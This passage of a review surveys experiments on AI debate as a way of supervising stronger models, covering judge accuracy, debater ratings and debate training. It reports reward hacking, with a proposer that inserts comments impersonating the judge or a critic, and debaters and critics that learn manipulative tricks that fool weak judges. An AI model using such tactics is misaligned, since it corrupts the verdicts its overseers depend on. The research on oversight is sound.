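| MMMU | College-level questions with images | Nothing |

Each question has one correct and one incorrect answer. For QuALITY, Kenton and colleagues reused questions from Khan and colleagues, who had chosen the most tempting wrong answer to each. For the other multiple-choice collections, Kenton and colleagues picked a wrong answer at random. For GSM8K, a model wrote 32 short programs for each problem, and the two answers were a program that gave the right result and one that didn't. For PrOntoQA, they created the wrong answer by taking a correct chain of reasoning and swapping every "is" and "is not". Outside QuALITY, nobody designed the wrong answers to be tempting, so a debater on the false side may have had few plausible arguments.

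Hiding a text doesn't always leave the judge ignorant. Kenton and colleagues note that models probably know many of the facts in BoolQ already.

### Small gains over direct answering

Before comparing debaters, Kenton and colleagues varied the judge while using one strong debater, Gemini Pro 1.5, which chose among four drafts. They sampled 128 questions from each collection. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all three types of task, but whether they were more accurate with debate than when answering directly depended on the judge.

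| Judge | Debate against direct answering, hidden-text tasks | Debate against direct answering, same-information text tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the questions with images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, the difference was not significant either (p = 0.11). On hidden-text tasks, every judge did best when it could read the text.

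Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit much from a debate, and that Gemini Pro 1.5 had little to gain from debates between copies of itself. They consider the two judges of intermediate strength the most informative about supervising stronger models, and debate helped those judges slightly or not at all. They also suspect that the judges' training prepared them to answer questions directly rather than to evaluate debates. Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict did not improve their accuracy and often reduced it, possibly because a weak judge's own reasoning displaced the better reasoning in the transcript.

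These results limit what better debaters could achieve. If hearing a strong debate hardly changes a judge's accuracy, replacing the debaters with weaker ones can't change it much either, unless the weaker ones make the judge less accurate than no debate would.

### Ratings for five debaters

Kenton and colleagues then rated five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5 with a single draft, and Gemini Pro 1.5 choosing among four drafts. Each wrote only opening arguments. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 cross-play pairings, drawn equally from the eight collections without images, and Gemini Pro 1.0 was a second judge.

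All five debaters had a positive truth advantage, and arguing for the truth was often easier, especially on the same-information tasks. But a judge who knows the answer gives the true side an advantage whatever the debaters argue. If a judge ignored the debaters completely and was right 85% of the time, every debater would have a truth advantage of about 300 points on the usual 400-point scale. A positive truth advantage on same-information tasks is therefore poor evidence that lies are easy to refute.

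The truth advantage rose slightly with aggregate rating on hidden-text tasks. On same-information tasks, Kenton and colleagues saw no clear trend.

Judge accuracy also rose with aggregate rating on hidden-text tasks. On same-information tasks, the five debaters had similar ratings, and the judge was about equally accurate with each. Kenton and colleagues write in the abstract that stronger debaters increase judge accuracy, "though more modestly than in previous studies", but most of the support for this comes from the tasks most like those in the earlier studies. They acknowledge that the finding on QuALITY may not carry over well to other tasks.

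With Gemini Pro 1.0 as the judge, the results were broadly similar, although Gemma 7B's arguments did relatively better.

The missing trend is weak evidence, partly because there were few debates. If the sampling was even, each pair of debaters met about 19 times on hidden-text tasks and 32 times on same-information text tasks. A win rate from 32 debates has a standard error of about nine percentage points, and the truth advantage is even less precise.

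The choice of judge also limits what the results show. Gemini Pro 1.5 was at least as capable as every debater it judged. It didn't need a weaker debater's help on a math problem it could solve, so the main ratings provide little evidence about a weak judge supervising strong debaters. The second judge comes closer to that situation, but only the two versions of Gemini Pro 1.5 were clearly stronger than it. A better test would have used a weak judge and several debaters that were all more capable than it.

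### Four drafts instead of one

Choosing among four drafts raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating but did not significantly raise judge accuracy. Though small, this comparison is informative because it keeps the model the same and changes only how hard the debater tries to persuade. Differences between Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 could be due to knowledge, reasoning or persuasiveness.

Kenton and colleagues call the result a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, since best-of-N stands in for training. The extra drafts may have helped the true and false sides about equally, which would leave accuracy unchanged however many drafts the debater wrote. But choosing among four drafts is weak selection, so the expected gain in accuracy may have been too small to detect.

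Cutting debates from three rounds to one didn't significantly change judge accuracy either. That makes it less worrying that the ratings use opening arguments, though a debater's rating could still depend on its rebuttals even if average accuracy doesn't.

### Wrong answers that the debater believes

Debaters assigned a side must often argue for wrong answers they would never have given. Kenton and colleagues therefore asked Gemini Pro 1.5 each question directly, then analyzed the existing debates and consultancies from the side it chose. It chose correctly on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of same-information text questions and 71% of questions with images.

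Judges were much more likely to reject the model's wrong answers after a debate than after a consultancy, but they did slightly worse with debate when the model was right. These results favor debate as a source of training signals, because the judge's main job is to notice when a stronger model is mistaken.

The same analysis casts some doubt on truth advantages measured with assigned sides. Consultants misled judges more often when defending a wrong answer they had chosen than one they had been assigned. Kenton and colleagues suggest that questions the model gets wrong are harder than average. If the same is true in debate, the true side has a smaller advantage on the questions where the debaters are mistaken, and an average over all questions hides this.

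### When the judge can answer alone

Kenton and colleagues suggest that debater strength mattered more on hidden-text tasks because judges there depend more on debaters for information they can't get themselves. Khan and colleagues had explained their own failures in much the same way, saying that a judge with the same information as the debaters can disregard the transcript entirely.

This could hide a real trend. In the earlier example of the invented debaters Weak and Strong, Strong beats Weak in 75% of their debates, and the judge is right 70% of the time with Weak and 80% with Strong. If the judge makes up its mind on four-fifths of the questions before reading any argument, and is right on 90% of those, the debaters affect only the remaining fifth.

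| | Judge always open to argument | Judge open on one question in five |
|---|---|---|
| Strong's win rate against Weak | 75% | 55% |
| Rating gap | 191 points | 35 points |
| Accuracy with Weak | 70% | 86% |
| Accuracy with Strong | 80% | 88% |

Accuracy still rises by five or six percentage points for every 100 rating points, but the two debaters are now so close in rating that the rise is hard to detect. With 640 questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about two percentage points, as large as the difference itself. Kenton and colleagues' same-information results, with ratings and accuracies both bunched together, could look like this whether better debaters helped on every question open to argument or didn't help at all.

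In a later experiment, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), extra rounds of debate helped more when the judge was weaker.

Kenton and colleagues read 24 same-information debates in which Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the wrong answer, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA. Their review suggests that the judge's own knowledge is only part of the explanation.

| Main cause of the wrong verdict | PrOntoQA | TruthfulQA |
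|---|---|---|
| Judge made a logical error | 11 | 1 |
| True side argued poorly | 1 | 2 |
| Question was ambiguous, and the false side used a reading that suited it | 0 | 6 |
| False side drew an inattentive judge to part of the question | 0 | 2 |
| Judge needed outside information | 0 | 1 |

In the logic puzzles, the judge needed the debaters' help even though it didn't need their information. The debater on the true side had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use what it pointed out. On TruthfulQA, by contrast, the false side talked the judge into a mistake in eight of the 12 failures.

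Poor arguments for the truth explain only three of the 24 failures. In Khan and colleagues' hidden-text debates, by contrast, the true side's poor choice of quotations contributed to two-thirds of human judges' mistakes. A better debater could prevent such mistakes by searching the story more thoroughly. It is less clear how a better debater could help a judge who has read the correct refutation and doesn't follow it, except by explaining it more simply.

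The review covers only the strongest judge's failures on two collections, so it can't show how many of the judge's correct verdicts depended on the debaters, or what would have happened with weaker debaters. A more direct test would record the judge's answer before each debate and check whether debater strength matters more on questions where the judge was unsure.

### Seven debaters on grade-school math

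Another experiment in 2024 repeated the rating test on GSM8K alone, with more debaters and a wider range of judges. The researchers generated 100 wrong answers with supporting proofs and paired them with correct ones. Seven models debated in a round-robin, taking one turn each, and four models judged. The researchers fitted ratings as Kenton and colleagues did.

Judge accuracy did not rise with debater rating. Debate was slightly better than consultancy but not consistently better than direct answering. With 100 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of four percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest trend, but it showed no sign of a strong one.

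The rankings suggest a further problem. The table shows where each debater ranked under each judge.

| Debater | Llama-2-7B judging | Llama-3-8B judging | GPT-3.5 Turbo judging | GPT-4o judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
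| Llama-2-7B | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

GPT-4o was one of the most capable models in the experiment, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo outranked it under every judge, including when GPT-4o was the judge. Claude 3 Sonnet outranked the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet under three of the four judges. Some of the other rankings may be due to judges favoring their own model family, but that can't explain why GPT-4o ranked fifth under its own judging.

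One possible explanation is that GPT-4o conceded more often when it had to defend a wrong proof. Separate ratings for each side, or a count of concessions, would show whether this happened.

Whatever the cause, a judge's approval was a poor guide to which model was better at math on these questions, and there was little reason to expect it to be a good guide to accuracy. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, by contrast, the more capable models generally won more, so a rise in accuracy with rating could reflect either skill at winning debates or general ability.

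### Khan and colleagues' earlier trials

Khan and colleagues did not vary the debaters' strength in any of their trials without a hidden text. Those trials are relevant here only because they show how little room stronger debaters had to improve judge accuracy.

GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten collections of questions. It could already answer more than 70% of the questions in each collection without a debate, which left limited room for improvement. Khan and colleagues therefore tried GPQA, where GPT-4 answered fewer than 40% of the questions correctly even with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, but the debaters lacked the knowledge to help.

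When the judge and debaters have the same information, a useful task therefore has to be hard for the judge but not for the debaters. Using Claude 2 to judge GPT-4 debates on MMLU questions should have come closer to this, but debate didn't help there either.

### A critic that knows better than the judge

Two papers from 2026 use much newer models. Neither rates debaters or compares several debaters before the same judge, so they provide only indirect evidence about the growth claim. They show when a judge can benefit from a debate at all.

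Elasky and colleagues studied 976 competitive-programming problems and the 120 puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one colored grid into another. The proposer and the critic are copies of one model, and the judge is a weaker model. The critic can agree with the proposer, so neither has to defend an answer it considers wrong. The baseline is a consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

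The table shows how much debate changed the judge's score, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions. It also shows how often the judge checked the claims itself when its verdict was correct.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score (points out of 100) | Judge checked claims: consultancy | Judge checked claims: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
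| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

A simpler prompt for the judge halved the first gain to 7.3 points, mostly because consultancy improved.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of merely summarizing them. Both conditions held in the three pairings that gained from debate and failed in the two that didn't. In those two, the critic was either slightly worse than the judge at classifying solutions or better by less than a point.

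Debate didn't always help when the debater was better than the judge at solving the problems. Qwen3.5-35B solved 65% of the programming problems alone and its judge solved 52%, but debate didn't help. Debate did help with Qwen3.5-122B, which had a smaller lead over its judge, 74% to 65%. Models were better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that wasn't enough to make debate help either.

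In the pairings that gained, the judge's score after a debate was within three points of the critic's, so the judge had in effect adopted the critic's ability to spot errors. Such a judge should therefore become more accurate when the critic gets better at spotting errors. If the critic only became more convincing, it would win more often but might leave the judge no more accurate, or less accurate.

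However, the proposer improves along with the critic. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work showing that larger models are better critics but also produce answers that are harder to criticize. Whether the judge becomes more accurate as both improve depends on which effect is larger, and these experiments can't show which it is because each judge faced only one debater.

Rebuttals again added no measurable benefit. In the pairings that gained from debate, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Together with similar results from Khan and colleagues and from Kenton and colleagues, this suggests that untrained debaters help mainly by giving the judge a second opinion, and that the long exchange of refutations in Irving and colleagues' proposal has not yet been shown to help.

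Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The two conditions also held or failed together every time, so the results can't show whether either would be enough alone. The researchers also warn that the comparison between critic and judge doesn't transfer directly to debates with assigned sides, where one debater has to defend a wrong answer no matter how well it can recognize wrong answers.

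### The same debaters before different judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* keeps the debaters fixed and varies the judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned a side, debated 100 pairs of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges included models from several developers and people without expertise in the subjects. Each judge chose a claim before and after the debate.

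| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% | Yes |

People gained the most, but they began below chance because the researchers had balanced the sample so that about half held a mistaken belief about the general topic. Their accuracy after the debate was still only 58%, compared with 49% in a separate group after consultancy. The nine-point difference is encouraging but not decisive, since with roughly 100 people in each group, its standard error would be about seven points.

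The model judges already knew many of the answers. To see whether debate could correct a mistaken judge, the researchers also instructed judges to hold either a true or a false belief about each topic. Accuracy then rose from 50% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 54% to 61% for GPT-4o, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% when it started with a false belief. These results are hard to interpret because a judge that kept its false belief may have been following instructions. The prompt told the judge to answer from an assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it good reasons.

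The researchers compare their results with those of Kenton and colleagues and tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between debater and judge is neither very small nor very large. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5 to learn from it, and Gemma-3-4B too weak to evaluate its arguments. The results for human judges don't fit this pattern easily, because they benefited from debate even though the researchers presume the gap was largest for them.

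If the suggestion is right, it complicates the growth claim, because improving the debaters while keeping the same judge widens the gap, which would at first make the judge more accurate and later less so. But using a weaker judge isn't equivalent to using stronger debaters. Gemma-3-4B may have failed because it couldn't follow any three-round debate, in which case its loss of accuracy doesn't show how a competent judge would cope with better debaters. Separating the two effects would require testing each of these judges with several debaters of different strength.

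## Tests in which debaters are trained to win

Best-of-N makes a debater more persuasive by picking among arguments the model has written, without changing the model. Reinforcement learning changes the model so that, on every later question, it is more likely to write arguments like those that won and less likely to write arguments like those that lost.

The difference between best-of-N selection and training matters most for rare tactics. Suppose one argument in 10,000 contains a phrase that almost always persuades this particular judge. Choosing the best of 16 drafts will find such a phrase about once in 600 arguments. A training run that samples 50,000 arguments will produce it about five times, and each win makes the debater more likely to use it again, so the trained debater may end up using it in every debate. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that uses best-of-N as a preview of debate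 training because it takes less compute, acknowledges that the method can't show whether a debater would learn tricks that work on a judge whatever the question.

Training also changes the opponent. Khan and colleagues selected drafts by pairing each one with a stand-in for the opponent's reply, but in self-play training the opponent is a copy of the debater and has learned everything the debater has. If exposing a trick is as easy to learn as using it, the trick stops helping the debater win. If exposing it is harder, or the judge ignores the exposure, both copies may adopt the trick and the judge's accuracy may fall.

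### Claude 2 debaters and a judge that learned with them

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained Claude 2 to debate QuALITY questions before a judge that couldn't read the story. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's. Its reward was the judge's score for its own answer minus the score for its opponent's answer. The researchers trained on 1,586 questions and tested on another 500. During the same run, they trained the judge, also a version of Claude 2, to predict the correct answer from the arguments.

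Published accounts of the result seem to conflict. Bowman reported in his talk that judge accuracy rose from 73% to 78% and that the debaters gained about 100 Elo points. But *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) cites this experiment among earlier attempts to train debaters that failed to make judges significantly more accurate.

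Both accounts are right, because the rise came from training the judge. The researchers saved three versions of the judge during its training and averaged each version's accuracy over the same set of debaters, which varied in how much training they had and how many drafts they chose from. They also trained a second judge on the same questions without showing it any arguments.

| Training steps | Accuracy of the judge that read arguments | Accuracy of the judge that read none |
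|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The debaters are the same in every row, so better debating can't explain the rise. The judge that saw no arguments didn't improve, which suggests that the other judge learned to weigh arguments rather than just guess better.

To isolate the debaters' contribution, the researchers kept the judge fixed and plotted its accuracy against the debaters' ratings. They saw no strong effect, but they thought Claude 2's limited ability was the likely reason and did not count the result heavily against debate. A shallow trend could have gone unnoticed, but a steep one would probably have been visible over 100 rating points. If each rating point had added half a point to the truth advantage, accuracy would have risen from 73% to about 78%, as much as it did from training the judge.

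Bowman's slides conclude that the whole system became better at finding the truth even as the dishonest debater became more effective. That fairly describes a judge and debaters who improve together, but it isn't evidence for the growth claim, which is about how better debaters affect the accuracy of an unchanged judge.

### Llama 3 debaters before a fixed judge

Arnesen and colleagues kept the judge fixed throughout. It was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had first trained to imitate human judges' verdicts on debates and consultancies from the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. The debaters were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and again only they could read the story. Each debate had two rounds, so each debater's second speech could answer the opponent's first.

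They first trained the debater to imitate speeches from those same experiments. It then generated its own training data by debating itself. In each debate, one copy wrote two versions of its opening speech while its opponent wrote one. The debate then split into two branches, one for each opening speech, and the same copy wrote two versions of its second speech in each branch. This produced four complete transcripts, and the judge stated its confidence in each. A second speech's score was the judge's confidence in its transcript, and an opening speech's score was the average for its two transcripts. Each debate therefore supplied three pairs of speeches, and both speeches in a pair argued for the same answer in the same situation.

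The researchers trained on these pairs with a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO). Standard DPO raises the probability of the better speech in each pair relative to the worse one, while keeping the model close to where it started. It uses only the fact that one speech was better, so a tiny difference counts as much as a large one. Arnesen and colleagues instead set a target for how strongly the model should prefer speech 1 to speech 2:

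target = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r1 − r2))),

where r1 and r2 are the judge's confidence in the debater's answer after each speech. If the two confidences are 80% and 60%, the target is 80%. If they are 70% and 69%, it is 52%, and the pair has little influence. None of this uses the correct answer.

This training had two rounds. Each round added 7,512 new pairs, and the second also reused the pairs from the first. The tests used 433 new questions and compared versions saved at different points of the final round. Against an average opponent from the group, the version that had only imitated speeches won 31% of the time and the fully trained version won 67%. The fully trained version won 82.5% of the debates between the two. Judge accuracy in self-play was four percentage points higher with the fully trained version (p < 10⁻⁶). The judge never saw these debaters' transcripts during its own training,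 so the gain must come from the debaters.

Four percent of 433 questions is about 17, too few to give such a small p-value from one verdict per question, so the test must count repeated verdicts on the same questions. The p-value is therefore stronger evidence of a gain on these questions than on new ones. The trend also held separately on easy and hard questions, which is some further support. Arnesen and colleagues separated easy from hard by whether the debater trained only to imitate speeches would have chosen to defend the correct answer.

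The gain in accuracy is also small next to the gain in strength. The judge was right 77% of the time on average across all versions of the debater. Around that level, four percentage points of accuracy correspond to roughly 40 rating points of truth advantage, while a win rate of 82.5% corresponds to a lead of about 270 points. The true lead is probably smaller, because Arnesen and colleagues averaged the judge's confidence over both assignments of sides before declaring a winner. This cancels out the advantage of having the easier answer and makes a slightly better debater win more often than it would if each debate counted separately. Even so, the debaters probably learned a good deal that helped them argue for false answers too.

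Some of what the debaters learned was clearly useful to a judge. The fully trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as the version before self-play. Its gains also carried over to GPT-4o, a judge it had not trained with. The debaters' win rates under GPT-4o correlated at 0.98 with those under the original judge, which makes it unlikely that they had mainly learned one judge's quirks.

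### What the opponent contributes

A consultant argues for only one answer, so comparing consultancy with debate can't show whether debate's benefit comes from the judge hearing both cases or from the debaters having an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues therefore added two stronger forms of consultancy and used the same trained consultant in all three forms. The accuracies below are averages over all versions of each model.

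| Protocol | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant arguing for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A consultant for each answer, read separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | A consultant for each answer, read together | 75% |
| Debate | Two debaters, each of whom has read the other's opening speech | 77% |

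Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy. Seven of those points come from showing the judge a case for both answers and letting it compare them, which leaves two for everything specific to debate. Rebuttal can't account for much of those two, because judges were just as accurate in separate experiments with one-round debates, where the debaters can't respond to each other.

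The trends differed more than the averages did. As training made the consultants more convincing, judge accuracy didn't change in any of the three versions. The judge believed the consultant 36% of the time before DPO and about half the time afterwards. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect assignments, a 14-point rise in the win rate with no change in accuracy means that the judge became 14 points more likely to believe correct and incorrect consultants alike. The consultants also came to repeat themselves, and by the end 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first.

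The same researchers' earlier, preliminary experiments were less favorable to debate. They used one-round debates between 16 debaters, made from versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral with different training data and different numbers of drafts. Judge accuracy rose with debater strength, but it rose almost identically in double consultancy, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats (p = 0.38). The researchers concluded that interaction between the debaters wasn't causing the trend.

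The two results conflict less than they seem to. In both one-round debate and double consultancy, the judge reads one speech for each answer. The protocols differ only in whether the models learned to win against an opposing speech or on their own, and only four of the 16 debaters had any DPO training. The preliminary experiments therefore mostly measured the effect of better base models, better examples and more drafts, which should help a consultant as much as a debater.

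In their final experiments, Arnesen and colleagues trained one-round debaters and consultants throughout. Judges were equally accurate with both at the start. In the second half of training, judges were more accurate with every saved version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was significant for all but the last consultant. Judge accuracy with consultants also trended slightly upward, but this could easily have been chance (p > 0.15).

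Training against an opponent seems to have produced better arguments, even though the opponent's replies added little. This suggests a different role for the opponent than the one Irving and colleagues had in mind. One explanation is that an unsupported claim looks weak beside a well-supported one, so it gets less reward in debate training than it would if the judge read it alone. The evidence for this is a gap of a few percentage points, on one kind of task, between models trained by one group.

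### Models that choose their own answers

Experiments in 2026 used mathematics instead of stories, and the model worked out its own answers instead of being assigned them. As in the debates Elasky and colleagues studied, a proposer writes a solution, a critic responds and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The proposer gets a higher reward when the judge accepts the solution, and the critic gets a higher reward when the judge rejects it. The critic is therefore always rewarded for opposing the solution, while the proposer can choose which answer to defend.

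A developer who trains a model this way wants better solutions, so the main measure of success becomes proposal accuracy, the share of solutions that are correct. Judge accuracy now means how often the judge accepts correct solutions and rejects incorrect ones. Proposal accuracy can rise while judge accuracy falls, and vice versa.

In a small project, researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. They compared two-turn and four-turn debates with a setup in which the proposer had no critic and another in which an answer key replaced the judge, which should give about the best result possible. Proposal accuracy rose in every case, and for both forms of debate it ended between the results of the two alternatives. But in the four-turn debates, judge accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge began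 rejecting correct solutions.

The critic had learned to denounce every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the four-turn version, it first agreed with the proposer and then attacked in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. When Qwen3-30B-A3B was the judge, the same thing happened more slowly, and the protocols' results were hard to distinguish because this judge could already recognize nearly all correct solutions.

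Proposals can improve under such a judge because training compares several solutions to the same problem. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of incorrect ones, and later accepts only 30% and 5%. If 80% of the solutions are correct, judge accuracy falls from 84% to 43%. The judge is still more likely to accept a correct solution than an incorrect one, so the proposer gains by being right. Verdicts like these can serve as a training signal for a while, but a developer couldn't rely on them to decide whether a particular solution is correct.

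Untrained critics had the opposite effect. In the pairings that gained from debate in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the critic lowered the judge's approval rate for incorrect solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often the judge rejected correct ones.

The project's results are preliminary. The main comparison comes from a single training run for each protocol, and the researchers had spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the proposer alone. The debaters' instructions also contained a note about seeking the truth, and nobody tested its effect separately. The researchers attribute the critic's behavior to the rules of the game, which always reward it for a rejection and let it speak last.

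*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a larger experiment at Google DeepMind that had a better outcome. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model served as both proposer and critic, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the fixed judge, and the problems were harder. When the proposer trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while its solutions got worse. It had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them.

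With a critic, the proposer did not pick up these habits, and the agreement between the judge's verdicts and the truth stayed stable for much longer. Proposal accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with an answer key, and stayed near its peak. This stability arguably matters more than the two-point gain, since a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

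The researchers also measured strength during training by matching proposers against critics from slightly earlier or later in the same run. Proposers got stronger until about 40% of the way through the run, and critics until about 25%. Proposal accuracy also leveled off at about 40%, so winning and solving problems correctly improved together in this experiment. Judge accuracy only held steady, which is less than the growth claim predicts but better than the decline without a critic.

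This balance depended on a 150-word limit for each critique. In early trials without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Even with the limit, the critic stopped conceding as training went on, although one version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. The training rewards also overrode the proposer's prompt. When the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems.

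A further test used the answer key to reward the critic for honesty. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as correct or incorrect when its reward depended only on that, but it improved slowly when its reward depended on persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict. At least with this judge, arguing successfully for the truth was a quite different skill from knowing it. The researchers suspect that progress was slow because the judge was stubborn or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

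### Does the critic have to learn too?

Debate training assumes that both sides should improve together. Arcadia Alignment tested this in 2026 using best-of-N selection on programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every combination. The researchers could then calculate the results if the proposer chose the best of ten solutions, with or without a critic that chose the most damaging of ten critiques.

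On the programming problems, solutions chosen only by the judge's approval won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic prevented this. Letting the critic choose its best critique made no significant difference to proposal accuracy on any of the three tasks, so a critic that just follows its prompt seemed to be enough.

The experiment at Google DeepMind suggests the opposite. In preliminary runs with a critic that didn't learn, debate did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes worse. The researchers concluded that it is essential to train the critic and the model it criticizes together, though they give few details of these runs.

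The disagreement may come from the difference between selection and training. A proposer choosing among ten solutions has little chance to find what a fixed critic overlooks, but one that trains for thousands of debates may find a gap and use it every time. Arcadia Alignment also suspects that it didn't push the proposer hard enough for a better critic to matter. Its main analysis covered only 28 problems, so it could have missed a small benefit.

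### Fixed and trained judges

The table compares the experiments that trained debaters. Only the first trained the judge at the same time.

| Debaters | Task | Judge | Training | Change in strength | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 (2023) | Hidden story, one round | Claude 2, trained alongside | Reinforcement learning, plus best-of-N | About +100 Elo points | Judge: 73% to 78% from its own training, no clear trend with debater strength |
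| Llama 2 and Mixtral (2024) | Hidden story, one round | GPT-4-Turbo, trained beforehand | DPO for one model in four, plus best-of-N | Higher win rate after DPO and with more drafts | Judge: rose with strength, but equally in double consultancy |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | Hidden story, two rounds | GPT-4-Turbo, trained beforehand | DPO on self-play debates | Win rate from 31% to 67% | Judge: +4 points |
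| Qwen3-30B-A3B (2026) | Mathematics, nothing hidden | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | Reinforcement learning | No cross-play results | Proposals: rose. Judge: fell sharply in four-turn debates |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-class (2026) | Mathematics, nothing hidden | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, untrained | Reinforcement learning | Rose until about 40% of training | Proposals: peak 2 points above training without a critic. Judge: about level |

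("Untrained" means that the researchers did not train the model specifically to judge debates.)

On the hidden-text tasks, training the judge helped at least as much as training the debaters. It raised accuracy by about five points with Claude 2, and from 69% to 74% over the same set of debaters in the preliminary experiments with Llama 2 and Mixtral. Arnesen and colleagues found the largest gain from training debaters while keeping the judge fixed, which was four points.

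Training judges also made them harder to fool. In early runs with Claude 2, when the researchers were training only the debater, it learned a stock opening for wrong answers. It admitted that the other answer looked right at first glance, then claimed that a closer look favored its own. The untrained judge favored this opening, but the trick stopped being a problem once the researchers trained the judge too. GPT-4-Turbo had similar weaknesses as a judge. Its error rate rose by ten percentage points when the side defending the false answer restated that answer at the start and end of a speech, or ended by imitating the format of a verdict in its own favor. Neither trick had any effect after GPT-4-Turbo was trained on human verdicts.

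But judges need training data. The Claude 2 judge was trained on the correct answers, which a developer won't have for the questions that debate is meant to settle. Arnesen and colleagues' judge was trained on human verdicts, about 10% of which were wrong, and people can give good verdicts only on debates they can follow. To get around this, the Anthropic researchers proposed training the judge on tasks with known answers, freezing it, and then training new debaters on a different task to see whether the judge's verdicts stay reliable. None of the experiments in the table did this.

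## Why the truth advantage may not grow with debater skill

A debater's truth advantage stops growing when greater skill helps it defend false answers as much as true ones, and shrinks when greater skill helps it defend false answers more. There are several reasons to expect this, which call for different remedies. Some would also affect the correct and incorrect ratings differently.

### Judges who can't follow the decisive point

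A refutation only helps if the judge recognizes it as one. Suppose a judge is right in 95% of the debates it can follow and guesses in the rest. If it can follow 60% of the debates between weak debaters, it is right 77% of the time, which corresponds to a truth advantage of about 210 Elo points. Stronger debaters may argue about finer details, so that the judge can follow only 30% of their debates. Its accuracy then falls to about 64% and the truth advantage to less than 100 Elo points, even though the true side argues better.

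The correct rating would level off, because better refutations would no longer win more debates. The incorrect rating would keep rising, because a debater arguing a false case wins half the time, instead of losing most of the time, when the judge can't assess that case.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested weak judges on very hard exam questions. They used two pairs of capable models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The models in each pair answered the questions separately, and the researchers kept the 620 cases in which exactly one of the two was right. Each model then defended its own answer over five rounds to a much weaker judge, which could see everything the debaters saw.

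| What the judge had | Average judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A five-round debate | 49.2% |
| Both models' arguments, written independently | 57.0% |
| A discussion in which the models could change their answers | 62.1% |

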